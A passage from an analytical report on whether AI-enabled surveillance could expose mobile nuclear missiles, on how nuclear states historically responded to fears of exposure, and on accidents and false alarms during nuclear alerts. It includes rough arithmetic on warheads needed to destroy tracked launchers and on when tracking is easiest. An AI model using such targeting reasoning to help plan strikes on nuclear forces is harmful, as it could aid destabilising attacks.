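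Sending the attacking missile its target's new position in flight would change the result most, because one warhead could then be enough. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, for fear that an enemy could interfere with them or even divert the warhead. Its ballistic-missile warheads also can't steer after they separate from the missile, about ten minutes after launch. In a 30-minute flight, an update sent at separation would be 20 minutes old when the warhead arrived, so the attacker would need eight warheads for a target on open ground or three for one on a road.

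Crews who know when satellites will pass overhead can move their launchers between passes and stop under cover. With fifty passes a day, they have an average of 29 minutes between passes, which is enough to drive 19 kilometres but perhaps not enough to pack up, move and hide again. Frequent passes may therefore keep launchers from moving, even without finding them. Because a parked launcher is no better protected than a parked truck, it is safe only as long as its hiding place is secret.

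### The Scud hunt and the wars with Iran

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 88 Scud-type missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, according to the Atlantic Council. The American-led coalition flew about 1,500 strikes against the launchers over 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The US Air Force's own survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. They seem to have hit mostly decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles with similar heat and radar signatures.

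Long and Green give five reasons why the coalition's failed hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers is weak evidence about how a nuclear attack on mobile missiles would go. The coalition had not mapped the launchers' hiding places before the war. Iraqi crews used landlines and couriers, which left few signals to intercept. The attackers used aircraft with conventional bombs, which need a much more exact position than a nuclear warhead does. A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, so it is easier to move and hide. The stakes were also low enough that pilots avoided risks they would have taken to stop a nuclear missile.

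The lack of mapping and the use of conventional bombs are the strongest of these reasons. The point about landlines is weaker, because a nuclear state could also choose to communicate that way if it accepted slower retaliation. In 2003, American forces prepared much better for a second Scud hunt. Fifteen intelligence agencies and commands mapped roads and hiding places, but no Scuds appeared, so the method went untested.

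Iran is a more recent test. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Israel destroyed more than half of Iran's missile launchers during their 12-day war in June 2025. A larger American and Israeli campaign began in late February 2026. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War*, Iran had dispersed its mobile launchers and underground depots well enough to keep the attackers from destroying them all. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) is less reassuring for North Korea and includes road-mobile missiles among the things the country needs to address.

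Both readings can be right. If Netanyahu's figure is accurate, hunting launchers works far better than it did in 1991. But destroying half of a 40-launcher force over 12 days would still leave 20 launchers, far too many for the strike to count as disarming. Iran was also firing missiles throughout, and each launch gives away a launcher's position, while a nuclear force waiting in tunnels would not reveal itself this way.

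### From North Korea to Russia

The table uses rounded figures for land area and rough public estimates of launchers.

| Country | Land area | Mobile launchers | Land per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 120,000 km² | About 40 for one class of missile in 2017; more in total | 3,000 km² |
| Pakistan | 800,000 km² | About 100 | 8,000 km² |
| China | 9.4 million km² | More than 100 intercontinental and perhaps 250 intermediate-range | 27,000 km² |
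| Russia | 16.4 million km² | About 200 intercontinental | 82,000 km² |

North Korea is the most exposed. Forty circles of 4,070 square kilometres would more than cover the country, while 200 of them would cover 5% of Russia. North Korea's air defences are also weak enough for stealth drones to be a serious threat. Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that their North Korean results do not carry over directly to Russia or China, as Ludvik (2017) notes in *Article Review 88*. Lieber and Press also wrote in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge", even though hiding them is getting harder.

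The threat to Pakistan's mobile missiles depends on which country is searching for them. The United States has better sensors, but India is close enough for its missiles to arrive in about ten minutes. With that flight time and continuous tracking, two large warheads would be enough to destroy each launcher, or 200 for the whole force. India has about 190 warheads, most of them probably much less powerful than the table of flight times assumes, and its coverage of Pakistan's roads is far from continuous.

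China can hide its mobile missiles in tunnels and mountains and among heavy truck traffic. Russia has the most land and strong air defences, yet its leaders have at times lost confidence in their mobile missiles. Both countries' missiles are less safe than land area suggests, because launchers usually stay within reach of their garrisons and on roads that can bear their weight. A searcher can therefore ignore most of Siberia.

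### Why leaving the garrison is risky

Dispersal protects a force because the area to search grows quickly. One hour after leaving its garrison, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. After three hours, that area grows to about 45,000 square kilometres.

Dispersal protects mobile launchers only if they get away unseen. A moving convoy shows up on moving-target radar, uses its radios and passes any ground sensors along the route. If a drone or a chain of satellites picks it up at the gate and never loses it, the area where it could be doesn't grow. The best place to start following a launcher is therefore just outside its base, as with a submarine. The defender can make tracking harder by sending out all its launchers at once, at night, with decoys, but to the rival that looks even more like preparation for war.

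Fetter and Sankaran also warn that even a rival that can't follow launchers in the field may see crews preparing to leave and be tempted to strike in the last hours when it still knows where all the launchers are. A defender who expects this has reason to disperse early, before a crisis is serious enough to justify it. Bracken writes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, so nobody knows how a rival with modern satellites would react.

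### What would settle the question

A realistic trial would give better evidence of whether searchers can find mobile missiles than further satellite launches would. The United States has no land-based mobile nuclear missiles, but it could hide some of its army's conventional launchers among decoys and civilian traffic for several weeks and let the searchers use every tool they have. The trial would need to measure how often the searchers, at a moment they hadn't chosen, knew a launcher's position to within a few kilometres and then tracked it for the next half-hour. They would need about 300 successes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that they fail less than 1% of the time. Even with a failure rate near 1%, they couldn't be sure of destroying every launcher in a force of 40.

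A government is unlikely to publish such a trial, but outsiders could see some of what a working system would need. Thousands of radar satellites would be visible in orbit. Tests might reveal that a new missile can change course in flight, though the link that sends it a target would be easier to conceal. Stationing missiles within ten minutes' flight of a rival's launchers would be hard to hide.

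The state that owns the launchers can test sooner how easily they can be found, much as a navy can with recordings of its own submarines. It can buy commercial radar and optical images of its exercises, run the best available recognition software on them, and count the launchers the software finds and the trucks it mistakes for launchers. A rival's military satellites will be better than commercial ones, so if the software finds most of the launchers in commercial images, the government has good reason to worry.

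## How states have reacted when they thought their forces were exposed

Nuclear-armed governments have often feared that a rival could destroy their weapons before they could use them. They have usually responded by hiding the weapons better or building more, and less often by putting them on higher alert. Nobody has yet traced a change in alert level to fear of AI-enabled detection, so this section relies on how governments reacted to earlier fears.

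The strongest evidence that states raise alert levels when their forces seem exposed comes from the United States in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, when American bombers were based at airfields in known locations. By 1960 the US Air Force kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes. The government also hurried missile submarines and silo missiles into service, and President Eisenhower authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. But unlike submarines and mobile missiles, the bombers had never relied on hiding, and a bomber that took off by mistake could turn back, which a launched missile cannot do.

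### Soviet submarines in home waters

The first large class of Soviet missile submarines, which Western navies called Yankee, carried missiles with a range of only about 2,400 to 3,000 kilometres. To threaten American cities, the boats based in the north had to sail past Iceland into the Atlantic, where American seabed hydrophones could hear them. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began selling secrets to the KGB in the late 1960s, helped the Soviet navy learn how well the Americans could follow its boats.

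During the 1970s the Soviet navy moved its newer submarines into defended bastions in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Their missiles could fly nearly 8,000 kilometres, far enough to reach the United States from there. It also assigned many of its ships and attack submarines to guard them, and built quieter boats.

The Soviet case is the closest historical match to the danger from AI, because the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and the Soviet Union found out. It responded mostly by moving the submarines to a better hiding place. The Soviet navy kept a much smaller share of its missile submarines at sea than the US Navy did. Some crews in port stood ready to fire from the pier, which the missiles' longer range made possible. The retreat therefore made a quick launch easier, even though it gave leaders no new reason to hurry.

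Fear of tracking was only one cause. Soviet designers had started work on the long-range missile in the mid-1960s, before Walker sold any secrets, and it had other advantages, such as shorter voyages and easier communications. The Soviet Union could respond slowly because it also had more than a thousand missiles in silos. A state that relied on one or two submarines might not have waited a decade for a better missile.

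### Moscow's fear of a surprise attack

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for a possible surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and military intelligence set up a programme to look for signs of an attack, called RYAN from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad counted lit windows in government buildings at night and watched for blood drives. Some reported what their superiors in Moscow had asked for without believing it, and their superiors treated the reports as evidence.

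The programme also used a computer model that scored Soviet power against an American score fixed at 100. According to a 1990 review by the US president's intelligence advisory board, the programme's analysts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously weak at 40, and in 1984 the score stood at 45. It is unclear how much weight Soviet leaders gave this number. RYAN searched for warning signs and did not itself ready any weapons, but such a low score could have made an ambiguous report look more alarming.

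Soviet leaders worried more about dying before they could order retaliation than about losing hidden missiles. NATO was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners believed these could hit command posts around Moscow within about eight minutes.

The Soviet Union responded with Perimeter, a backup command system that entered service in the mid-1980s. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz writes that if the system detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the General Staff and wait for a response. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Horowitz also notes that accounts differ and that the system may never have been fully deployed. Geist and Lohn write that the Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic version, nicknamed the Dead Hand,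 but chose one that kept a person in the loop.

Perimeter may have made launch on warning less tempting. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on the system, argued that leaders who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that someone would retaliate if they died. If he was right, Perimeter reduced the danger from false alarms but added the dangers of pre-delegation.

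The clearest Soviet alert of the period came in November 1983, during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. According to American documents published in 2021, Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany went on heightened alert, and one squadron in each regiment was to be ready with nuclear bombs within 30 minutes. The aircraft were at known airfields and were not a hidden second-strike force.

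Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Several have searched Soviet-bloc archives and found little sign of panic. Armed forces also often raise their readiness during a rival's exercises, so the Soviet activity may not have been a sign of fear. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, noticed the unusual activity and advised against raising the Western alert level in response, and the spiral described earlier did not begin.

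### Russia's return to silo missiles

Around 2000, Russia planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap the large silo missiles it had inherited from the Soviet Union. It later changed this plan and developed the Sarmat, a heavy silo missile with several warheads. Geist and Lohn attribute the change partly to fear that the United States could find the mobile missiles. Because a silo by itself is unlikely to survive an attack, they conclude that Russia now means to fire while an attack is under way instead of waiting until it ends. They also describe Mozyr, a defensive system intended to make incoming warheads explode slightly too far from the silo to destroy it.

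If they are right, fear for the safety of hidden missiles led directly to a more dangerous launch policy, as the pessimists predict. But they write only that the leaders' anxieties "seem to have changed this calculus", and cite no Russian document as evidence. The Soviet Union could already launch on warning in the 1980s, so Russia at most came to rely more on an option it already had.

There are other good explanations for the Sarmat. Russia renounced START II, a treaty that would have banned silo missiles with several warheads, in June 2002, one day after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. The Sarmat also replaces an ageing Soviet missile built in Ukraine. And Russia has continued to buy new mobile launchers, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought the United States could find them all.

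Russia developed Status-6, now called Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a huge warhead. Russian television showed a briefing slide about it in November 2015, supposedly by accident. Geist and Lohn interpret it as a last-ditch way to retaliate after an American first strike, and attribute it to worries about both American targeting and missile defences. Poseidon would take days to cross an ocean, so developing it was a very different response from putting nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert.

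### What China has built, and what it keeps ready

For decades China accepted more exposure than the United States or the Soviet Union would have. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese-language sources to show that leaders in the 1980s considered their force sufficient once it could hit Soviet cities, and then stopped expanding it. China could barely retaliate against the United States, but the United States was then close to being an ally. Exposure did not worry Chinese leaders much unless they also expected a conflict.

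After Chinese and Soviet forces clashed on their border in March 1969, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites. China rushed the warhead for its DF-3 missile into production before the proof test, according to Zhang. In October, fearing a surprise attack, it moved its leaders out of Beijing and put its armed forces on alert, including, by some accounts, its few nuclear missiles. China's response was roughly what the pessimists expect from a state with a small, exposed arsenal when an attack seems imminent.

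China has responded to American power more slowly, mostly by building more warheads and silos. Zhang writes that Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and decided how large its new force would be during the military reforms of 2015–16. China's arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620, and since 2020 it has built some 320 silos in three desert fields. Zhang thinks the main motive was fear that the old force would not survive American attacks and missile defences.

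China's silos in open desert give an attacker many more targets, though the silos themselves are not hidden. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) estimates that China has probably loaded more than 100 of them. An attacker who did not know which ones were loaded would need 640 warheads to aim two at each of the 320 silos.

The Pentagon thinks these missiles are also meant for an "early warning counterstrike", its term for a Chinese version of launch on warning. China launched two more satellites in 2024 and early 2025 that probably carry infrared sensors for detecting missile launches, and its large ground radars can probably confirm what the satellites detect. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. The Pentagon expects China to keep refining and practising this capability until the end of the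 decade.

A state can build such a system without keeping its weapons on high alert. China still keeps most of its warheads in storage, and Kristensen and colleagues doubt that President Xi would normally give them to a military whose missile commanders he has been purging. But the researchers can match the Pentagon's estimate of China's stockpile only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. If those warheads exist, China could mount them on missiles in a crisis.

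Some Chinese statements suggest that China could launch faster. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) quotes Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, who wrote in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before enemy warheads landed. Only missiles already fitted with warheads could be launched that quickly. China may keep a few such missiles, or Yang may have been describing a goal or trying to impress foreign readers.

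The Pentagon believes China is probably also developing jammers that would help hide its missile launchers from radar satellites, which can take images through cloud.

### North Korea's automatic strike

A law North Korea passed in September 2022 leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons with Kim Jong Un and requires the nuclear forces to be ready to carry out an order immediately. If an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance. The law also permits nuclear use when North Korea judges that an attack on its leaders is approaching, and a false belief that one is approaching would meet that condition.

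South Korea openly plans to strike the North's leadership in a war, and these clauses clearly reflect fear of such a strike. Kim could want this law even if his launchers were perfectly hidden, since they would be useless if nobody could order them to fire. The law does not specify whether "automatically" means launch by a computer or by officers with standing orders. Nobody outside North Korea knows whether its units keep warheads fitted to their missiles.

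North Korea has protected its missiles mainly by hiding them. It has dug tunnels, launched missiles from a train in 2021, and launched one from beneath a reservoir in 2022.

### Pakistan, India and the crisis of May 2025

The best Pakistani example of a fear of being found involves the United States. Within days of the September 2001 attacks, Pakistan reportedly moved nuclear components to new secret sites in case the Americans tried to destroy or seize them. After American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011, The Atlantic reported that the military was moving warheads in ordinary vans with little visible protection to avoid notice by American intelligence. Pakistan rejected such reports. If they were accurate, its efforts to avoid detection made theft easier but did not shorten the time to launch.

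During the May 2025 conflict, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani bases. Su and colleagues write that the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the centres that control Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

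A BrahMos flies about one kilometre a second, so the missile would have been 30 to 45 kilometres away. Nobody could have identified it, reached the prime minister and authorised retaliation in 30 to 45 seconds, and Pakistan in effect absorbed the attack. According to reports that day, the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that the body had met. There is no public evidence that either country moved warheads. In August, Pakistan announced a new rocket force for conventional missiles.

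Su and colleagues think such short warning gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI in its nuclear response. It might, but with only 45 seconds of warning, Pakistan could gain much more by moving its command centres away from an air base that India is likely to bomb.

*The Algorithm and the Bomb*, an opinion article (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026), describes AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert that never happened. The audio circulated on social media along with fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. A nervous Indian government could have raised its own alert level in response, but it is not known to have done so.

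India has been making its forces readier, though its reasons are hard to separate. It now seals some Agni missiles in canisters, which allow crews to keep warheads fitted for long periods. Su and colleagues report that some analysts see this as preparation for launch on warning, and that India has reportedly negotiated to buy long-range warning radars from Russia. But canisters also protect missiles from weather and make them easier to move, and observers cannot tell from outside whether a missile has its warhead fitted. Pakistan is developing a missile with several warheads, partly to get past Indian missile defences.

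### Who names AI as the threat

Su and colleagues quote a warning in a 2018 Tsinghua University paper that China and Russia increasingly feared that technology for tracking mobile launchers would eventually threaten their ability to retaliate. The warning closely resembles a sentence that Geist and Lohn had published a few months earlier, so it may partly repeat an American view of Chinese fears. The New York Times review of Chinese military studies that Stanciuc summarises is better evidence that the concern is widespread among Chinese researchers.

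Researchers may worry about AI without the military acting on their concerns. China decided the size of its new force in 2015–16, and the examples of AI-specific fear that Su and colleagues cite date from 2018 and later. Fear of American sensors and precision weapons could well have influenced that decision, but fear of AI in particular probably did not. Fear of AI could still affect how China operates the force now.

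The Russian material in Geist and Lohn mostly describes AI as part of Russia's own weapons. Russian media have said that AI would help Poseidon avoid American defences and that Perimeter uses some form of AI. Russian military writers have argued fiercely about their country's vulnerability, but at least one article, from 2016, called the idea of a non-nuclear disarming strike dubious. Geist and Lohn believe that Moscow fears American AI, and may be right, but they quote no Russian official who says so.

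The most direct connection between AI and a change in nuclear forces appears in a 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, the paper warned that AI and better sensors could expose American missile submarines, and it recommended building mobile land-based missiles. This would hide weapons without requiring a higher alert level.

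Su and colleagues think that fear of AI could push a state toward launch on warning. They give no example of a state that has moved toward it for that reason, and they note that AI "has not yet been directly associated" with the early-warning efforts that launch on warning requires.

### Which fears led to which responses

| Case | Main fear | Higher alert | Hiding | More or new weapons | Authority given in advance |
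|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1957–60 | Missile attack on bomber bases | Yes | Missile submarines | Yes | Yes |
| China, 1969 | Soviet attack on nuclear sites | Yes, briefly | Little known | Warheads rushed into production | None known |
| Soviet submarines, 1970s | American tracking | Some boats ready in port | Defended home waters | Longer-range missiles | None known |
| Soviet Union, 1981–85 | Surprise attack on leaders | Some aircraft in 1983 | Mobile missiles | Yes | Perimeter |
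| Russia since 2000 | Disarming strike and missile defence | Perhaps more reliance on launch on warning | Mobile missiles | Sarmat, Poseidon | Perimeter reportedly kept |
| China since 2011 | Disarming strike and missile defence | Faster launch possible, but warheads still stored | Tunnels, jammers | Yes | None known |
| North Korea, 2022 | Attack on Kim | Law requires it; practice unknown | Tunnels, train, reservoir | Yes | Law provides for it |
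| Pakistan since 2001 | American seizure, Indian attack | None known | Moving warheads | Yes | None known |
| India in recent years | Chinese and Pakistani attack | Canisters make it possible | Submarines | Yes | None known |

All of these states responded by building something, and nearly all also hid something. Clear cases of raised alert are rarer, but the table probably undercounts them, because a squadron that loads bombs for one night may leave no public trace, while a silo stays visible for decades.

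Most of the fears also developed over years, which gave governments time to build, whereas the pessimists worry mainly about a crisis, when there is no time. China raised its alert level in the 1969 crisis, and Soviet air units raised theirs in the tense autumn of 1983. Neither Pakistan nor India is known to have done so in May 2025. Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they make the pessimists' prediction look more plausible than the whole table does.

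Leaders have authorized nuclear use in advance when they feared that an attack would kill them or cut them off from their forces. Hiding missiles does not solve that problem. AI software that combines phone signals, camera footage and intercepted messages could help find a president as well as a missile launcher. If leaders come to fear this, they may be more likely to delegate authority than the submarine case suggests.

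### Do less confident states take greater risks?

Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI the more they trust their second-strike forces, but says the evidence to test this hypothesis does not yet exist. Russia's interest in underwater drones and uncrewed nuclear bombers and American reluctance to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft are both consistent with the hypothesis.

Differences in alert levels between countries fit the hypothesis poorly. The United States and Russia have the largest forces and the best chance of retaliating after an attack, yet they keep the most weapons ready to fire. Pakistan has far more reason to worry, but it apparently stores its warheads separately. One reason is that a high alert is expensive, since launch on warning requires satellites, radars and reliable communications. Leaders may also keep warheads locked up because they fear their own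 officers. Horowitz expects this distrust to make autocrats more interested in AI, because machines would let them rely on fewer soldiers, but so far the distrust may be keeping Chinese warheads in storage.

The hypothesis better explains how a single country's behavior changes over time. The Soviet Union built Perimeter as it grew more afraid for its leaders, and China began working toward a faster launch after it came to see the United States as its main adversary. North Korea fits less well, because it passed its 2022 law after a decade of successful missile tests had made its force much stronger. Kim may still have been afraid, or a larger arsenal may have allowed him to credibly threaten an immediate strike.

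The argument can also become circular. If the only evidence that a government lacked confidence is that it took a risk, the hypothesis can't be disproved. A fair test needs separate evidence of what leaders believed, such as meeting minutes or intelligence assessments, which usually remain secret for decades.

### Prestige and missile defence

A desire for prestige explains some of these weapons but little of the secrecy around them. Russia has advertised the Sarmat and Poseidon heavily, as one would expect if it wanted to impress people. But Perimeter remained secret for years, although a threat that the enemy does not know about cannot deter or impress anyone. China said almost nothing about its silo fields for five years, even though Western satellites could see them. It showed part of the programme in September 2026, according to the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list's report *FOTO Nakon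 godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026).

Missile defence is a stronger rival explanation, because better detection and better defences each make the other more threatening. If 20 missiles survive a first strike and defences can stop 15, five get through, but if better detection cuts the survivors to 15, none may get through. Zhang names both threats as motives for China's buildup, and it may be impossible to say how much each contributed.

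The two fears should lead to somewhat different purchases. A government worried mainly about missile defences would buy extra warheads, decoys that fly alongside them, and weapons such as Poseidon that avoid the defences. One worried mainly about detection would spend more on tunnels, jammers, dummy launchers and quieter submarines. Launching on warning could help with both, because more missiles would reach the defences together.

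### What would confirm or weaken the link

China's behaviour over the next few years will be the best test of whether fear of detection raises alert levels. If China fits warheads to its silo missiles in peacetime, that would be weak evidence of such an effect, though many people will take it as proof. Fear of missile defences, or simply the completion of its warning system, could have the same result.

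The timing of a change in alert level would be more informative. In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller predicted that exposed forces would all have to stand on high alert, which would give a state reason to react when a rival's surveillance improves. If China raised its alert level soon after the United States deployed satellites that could follow moving launchers, in a year when American missile defences had hardly changed, that would support the prediction. So would an official text or captured order citing AI tracking as the reason for a faster launch. The best evidence would come from mobile missile units, since they are the ones that concealment has protected. If they began to keep warheads fitted to their missiles in garrison while the silo missiles stayed as they were, missile defence would be a poor explanation for the change.

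The link between fear of detection and higher alert levels would look weaker if Chinese officers kept writing about American AI for another ten years while their government bought decoys and left the warheads in storage. It would also look weaker if alert levels rose mainly after attacks on political leaders or command centres. The strongest evidence against it would be a crisis in which a government with warheads within reach learned that a rival was tracking its launchers, but chose to move them without fitting the warheads.

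## What went wrong when nuclear forces were on alert

Dispersal looks like the safer answer to fear of detection, because it protects weapons without forcing leaders to decide faster. One of the fullest public accounts of what it involves is *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, written soon after the 1962 missile crisis by the American command's own historians, McMullen, Volan and colleagues. On 22 October, hours before President Kennedy told the public about the Soviet missiles in Cuba, air defence crews in the upper Midwest armed every available interceptor, many of them with a nuclear rocket for destroying bombers in flight. A third of the aircraft then flew to other airfields.

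The dispersal plan assumed that the aircraft would be away for a few hours, but they stayed away for a month. Bad weather closed one of the main dispersal fields on the first afternoon. An interceptor landing on a short, worn runway in Indiana ran into the safety barrier after its braking parachute failed. Many of the fields had only a single ordinary line to headquarters, and some could not receive coded messages by teleprinter. Crews had no good way to keep the nuclear rockets warm on parked aircraft. In November, aircraft ferried rockets back and forth every day for servicing, and the crews who unloaded them were short of people and equipment.

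The landing in Indiana was the only aircraft accident that McMullen and colleagues attribute directly to the emergency, and a safety team found no fault with how crews handled the weapons. That is a good record, but it covers about 45 aircraft in one region during a mild autumn, and the historians thought a winter dispersal would probably have had problems. Mobile launchers are better suited to operating away from base. But as Bracken notes, no country has fully dispersed its mobile missiles, so nobody knows how well crews would manage after three weeks away from base.

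Crews can also launch missiles by accident when there is no crisis. In March 2022, an Indian crew accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. It carried no warhead, and Pakistan did not retaliate. At a higher alert level, crews have more chances to make such a mistake, and the other country has more reason to assume that the launch was deliberate.

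### An alarm that could only mean war

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. The guard's warning set off sabotage alarms at other bases. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes how faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin set off the take-off klaxon instead of the sabotage alarm. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during the Cuban missile crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. According to NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, a commander who realised the mistake drove onto the runway to stop them.

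In McMullen and colleagues' account, the squadron at Duluth itself could not identify the signal and sent its alert aircraft towards the runway, then recalled them before any took off. The squadron had moved some of its interceptors to Volk two days earlier, so the two accounts may describe different parts of one event. In both, nuclear-armed aircraft prepared to take off because an animal on a fence had set off the signal.

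An alert can also spread authority over nuclear weapons, as the interceptors show. Each carried one pilot, and Sagan said in Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* that only the pilot's determination and training prevented the weapon's use. Safety rules normally require two people to be present with a nuclear weapon, which is impossible in flight in a single-seat aircraft.

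If a pilot had taken off, the most likely target would have been an American bomber. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's bombers and land-based missiles, had dispersed its aircraft on 23 October, and the air defence division in the same region had not known they were coming.

### A pilot lost over Siberia

Two days after the bear incident, an American U-2 took off from Alaska to collect air samples near the North Pole and detect fallout from Soviet nuclear tests. The flight went ahead despite the crisis. The northern lights hid the stars that the pilot, Charles Maultsby, was using to navigate, and he flew into Soviet airspace over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him.

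American interceptors took off from Alaska to protect Maultsby. Sagan found that, because of the alert, they carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of conventional ones. The rescue therefore put nuclear weapons under the control of individual pilots who might soon face Soviet fighters. Maultsby ran short of fuel, shut down his engine and glided much of the way back to Alaska, and the Soviet fighters did not reach him.

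The next day, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked Kennedy in a letter whether Moscow could easily have mistaken the intruding aircraft for a nuclear bomber. A stray aircraft would ordinarily have led to a diplomatic protest, but on 27 October it looked like a last reconnaissance flight before an attack.

### The submarine that the searchers found

That same night, American ships and aircraft forced B-59, a Soviet diesel-powered attack submarine, to surface near Cuba. The Americans did not know that it carried one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, has assembled the Soviet and American records.

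The submarine had to surface because its batteries were exhausted. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed into the conning tower and met searchlights, aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and bursts of cannon fire alongside. He thought war had started, and ordered the crew to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

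This order is famous, but the evidence for it is weaker than readers might expect. None of the four men whose accounts support it witnessed the exchange on the tower, and one of them commanded a different submarine. Arkhipov did witness it, but in his only known public talk on the subject, in 1997, he did not describe his own part or say that Savitsky had called for the nuclear torpedo. He did say that a captain could have dived on instinct without realising that the aircraft was firing past the boat rather than at it.

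Of all these cases, B-59 most closely resembles the danger from AI-enabled detection. A crew that relied on hiding learned that the enemy had found it. It could not easily ask Moscow what was happening, and its captain had to decide whether the people above were attacking, even though the Americans had sent Moscow a description of the signals they would use to order submarines to surface. A missile submarine would differ in important ways, because its weapons are for striking cities and bases, and firing one requires far more crew members. But its crew would also have to judge what its pursuers intended from inside the submarine.

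### A bomber sent to watch a radar

During the 1960s, the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack could not destroy all of them on the ground. On 21 January 1968, one of these B-52s caught fire near Thule air base in Greenland after a crew member put seat cushions too close to a heating vent. The crew bailed out, and one of the seven men died. The aircraft, which was carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed on the sea ice. The bombs' conventional explosives detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

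The bomber was circling Thule because the base had a large radar for detecting Soviet missiles. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a cable had failed. Sagan points out that this safeguard could itself have caused a false warning. If the aircraft had crashed into the base, the radar and its communications might have failed at the same time, as they would in a Soviet attack. A partial nuclear explosion would have made the crash look even more like an attack.

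For years, US bombers on airborne alert carried hydrogen bombs close to fuel and engines, with tired crews on board. In 1966, a B-52 was lost over Palomares, Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its bombs detonated. Conventional explosives also detonated when another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, and the United States stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert soon afterwards.

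### A signal sent at midnight

In October 1973, towards the end of a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev suggested that the Soviet Union might send troops to Egypt on its own. President Nixon's advisers met without him late on 24 October and raised the readiness of American forces around the world. They wanted Moscow to notice, but did not expect to fight a nuclear war.

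According to Sagan, mechanics repairing the alarm system at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan accidentally set off the klaxons. B-52 crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines before the duty officer recognised the mistake and called them back. As at Volk Field, an alarm designed to get crews moving quickly did so when there was no attack, but this time no aircraft reached the runway.

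The alert puzzled Soviet leaders, but they chose not to match it, and within a day or so the superpowers backed a United Nations force for Egypt. One side's alert therefore does not automatically lead to a spiral of alerts. But the Americans could not know in advance how Brezhnev would react, and a Soviet alert that night would have made any klaxon sounded by mistake harder to dismiss.

### What the screens showed in four false alarms

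On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a test had leaked into the live system, and satellites and radars had detected no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president on board. The false data ran for three minutes, and according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way.

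A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent other command centres a test message in the same format as an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some zeros with twos. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, uses declassified records to reconstruct the events of 3 June.

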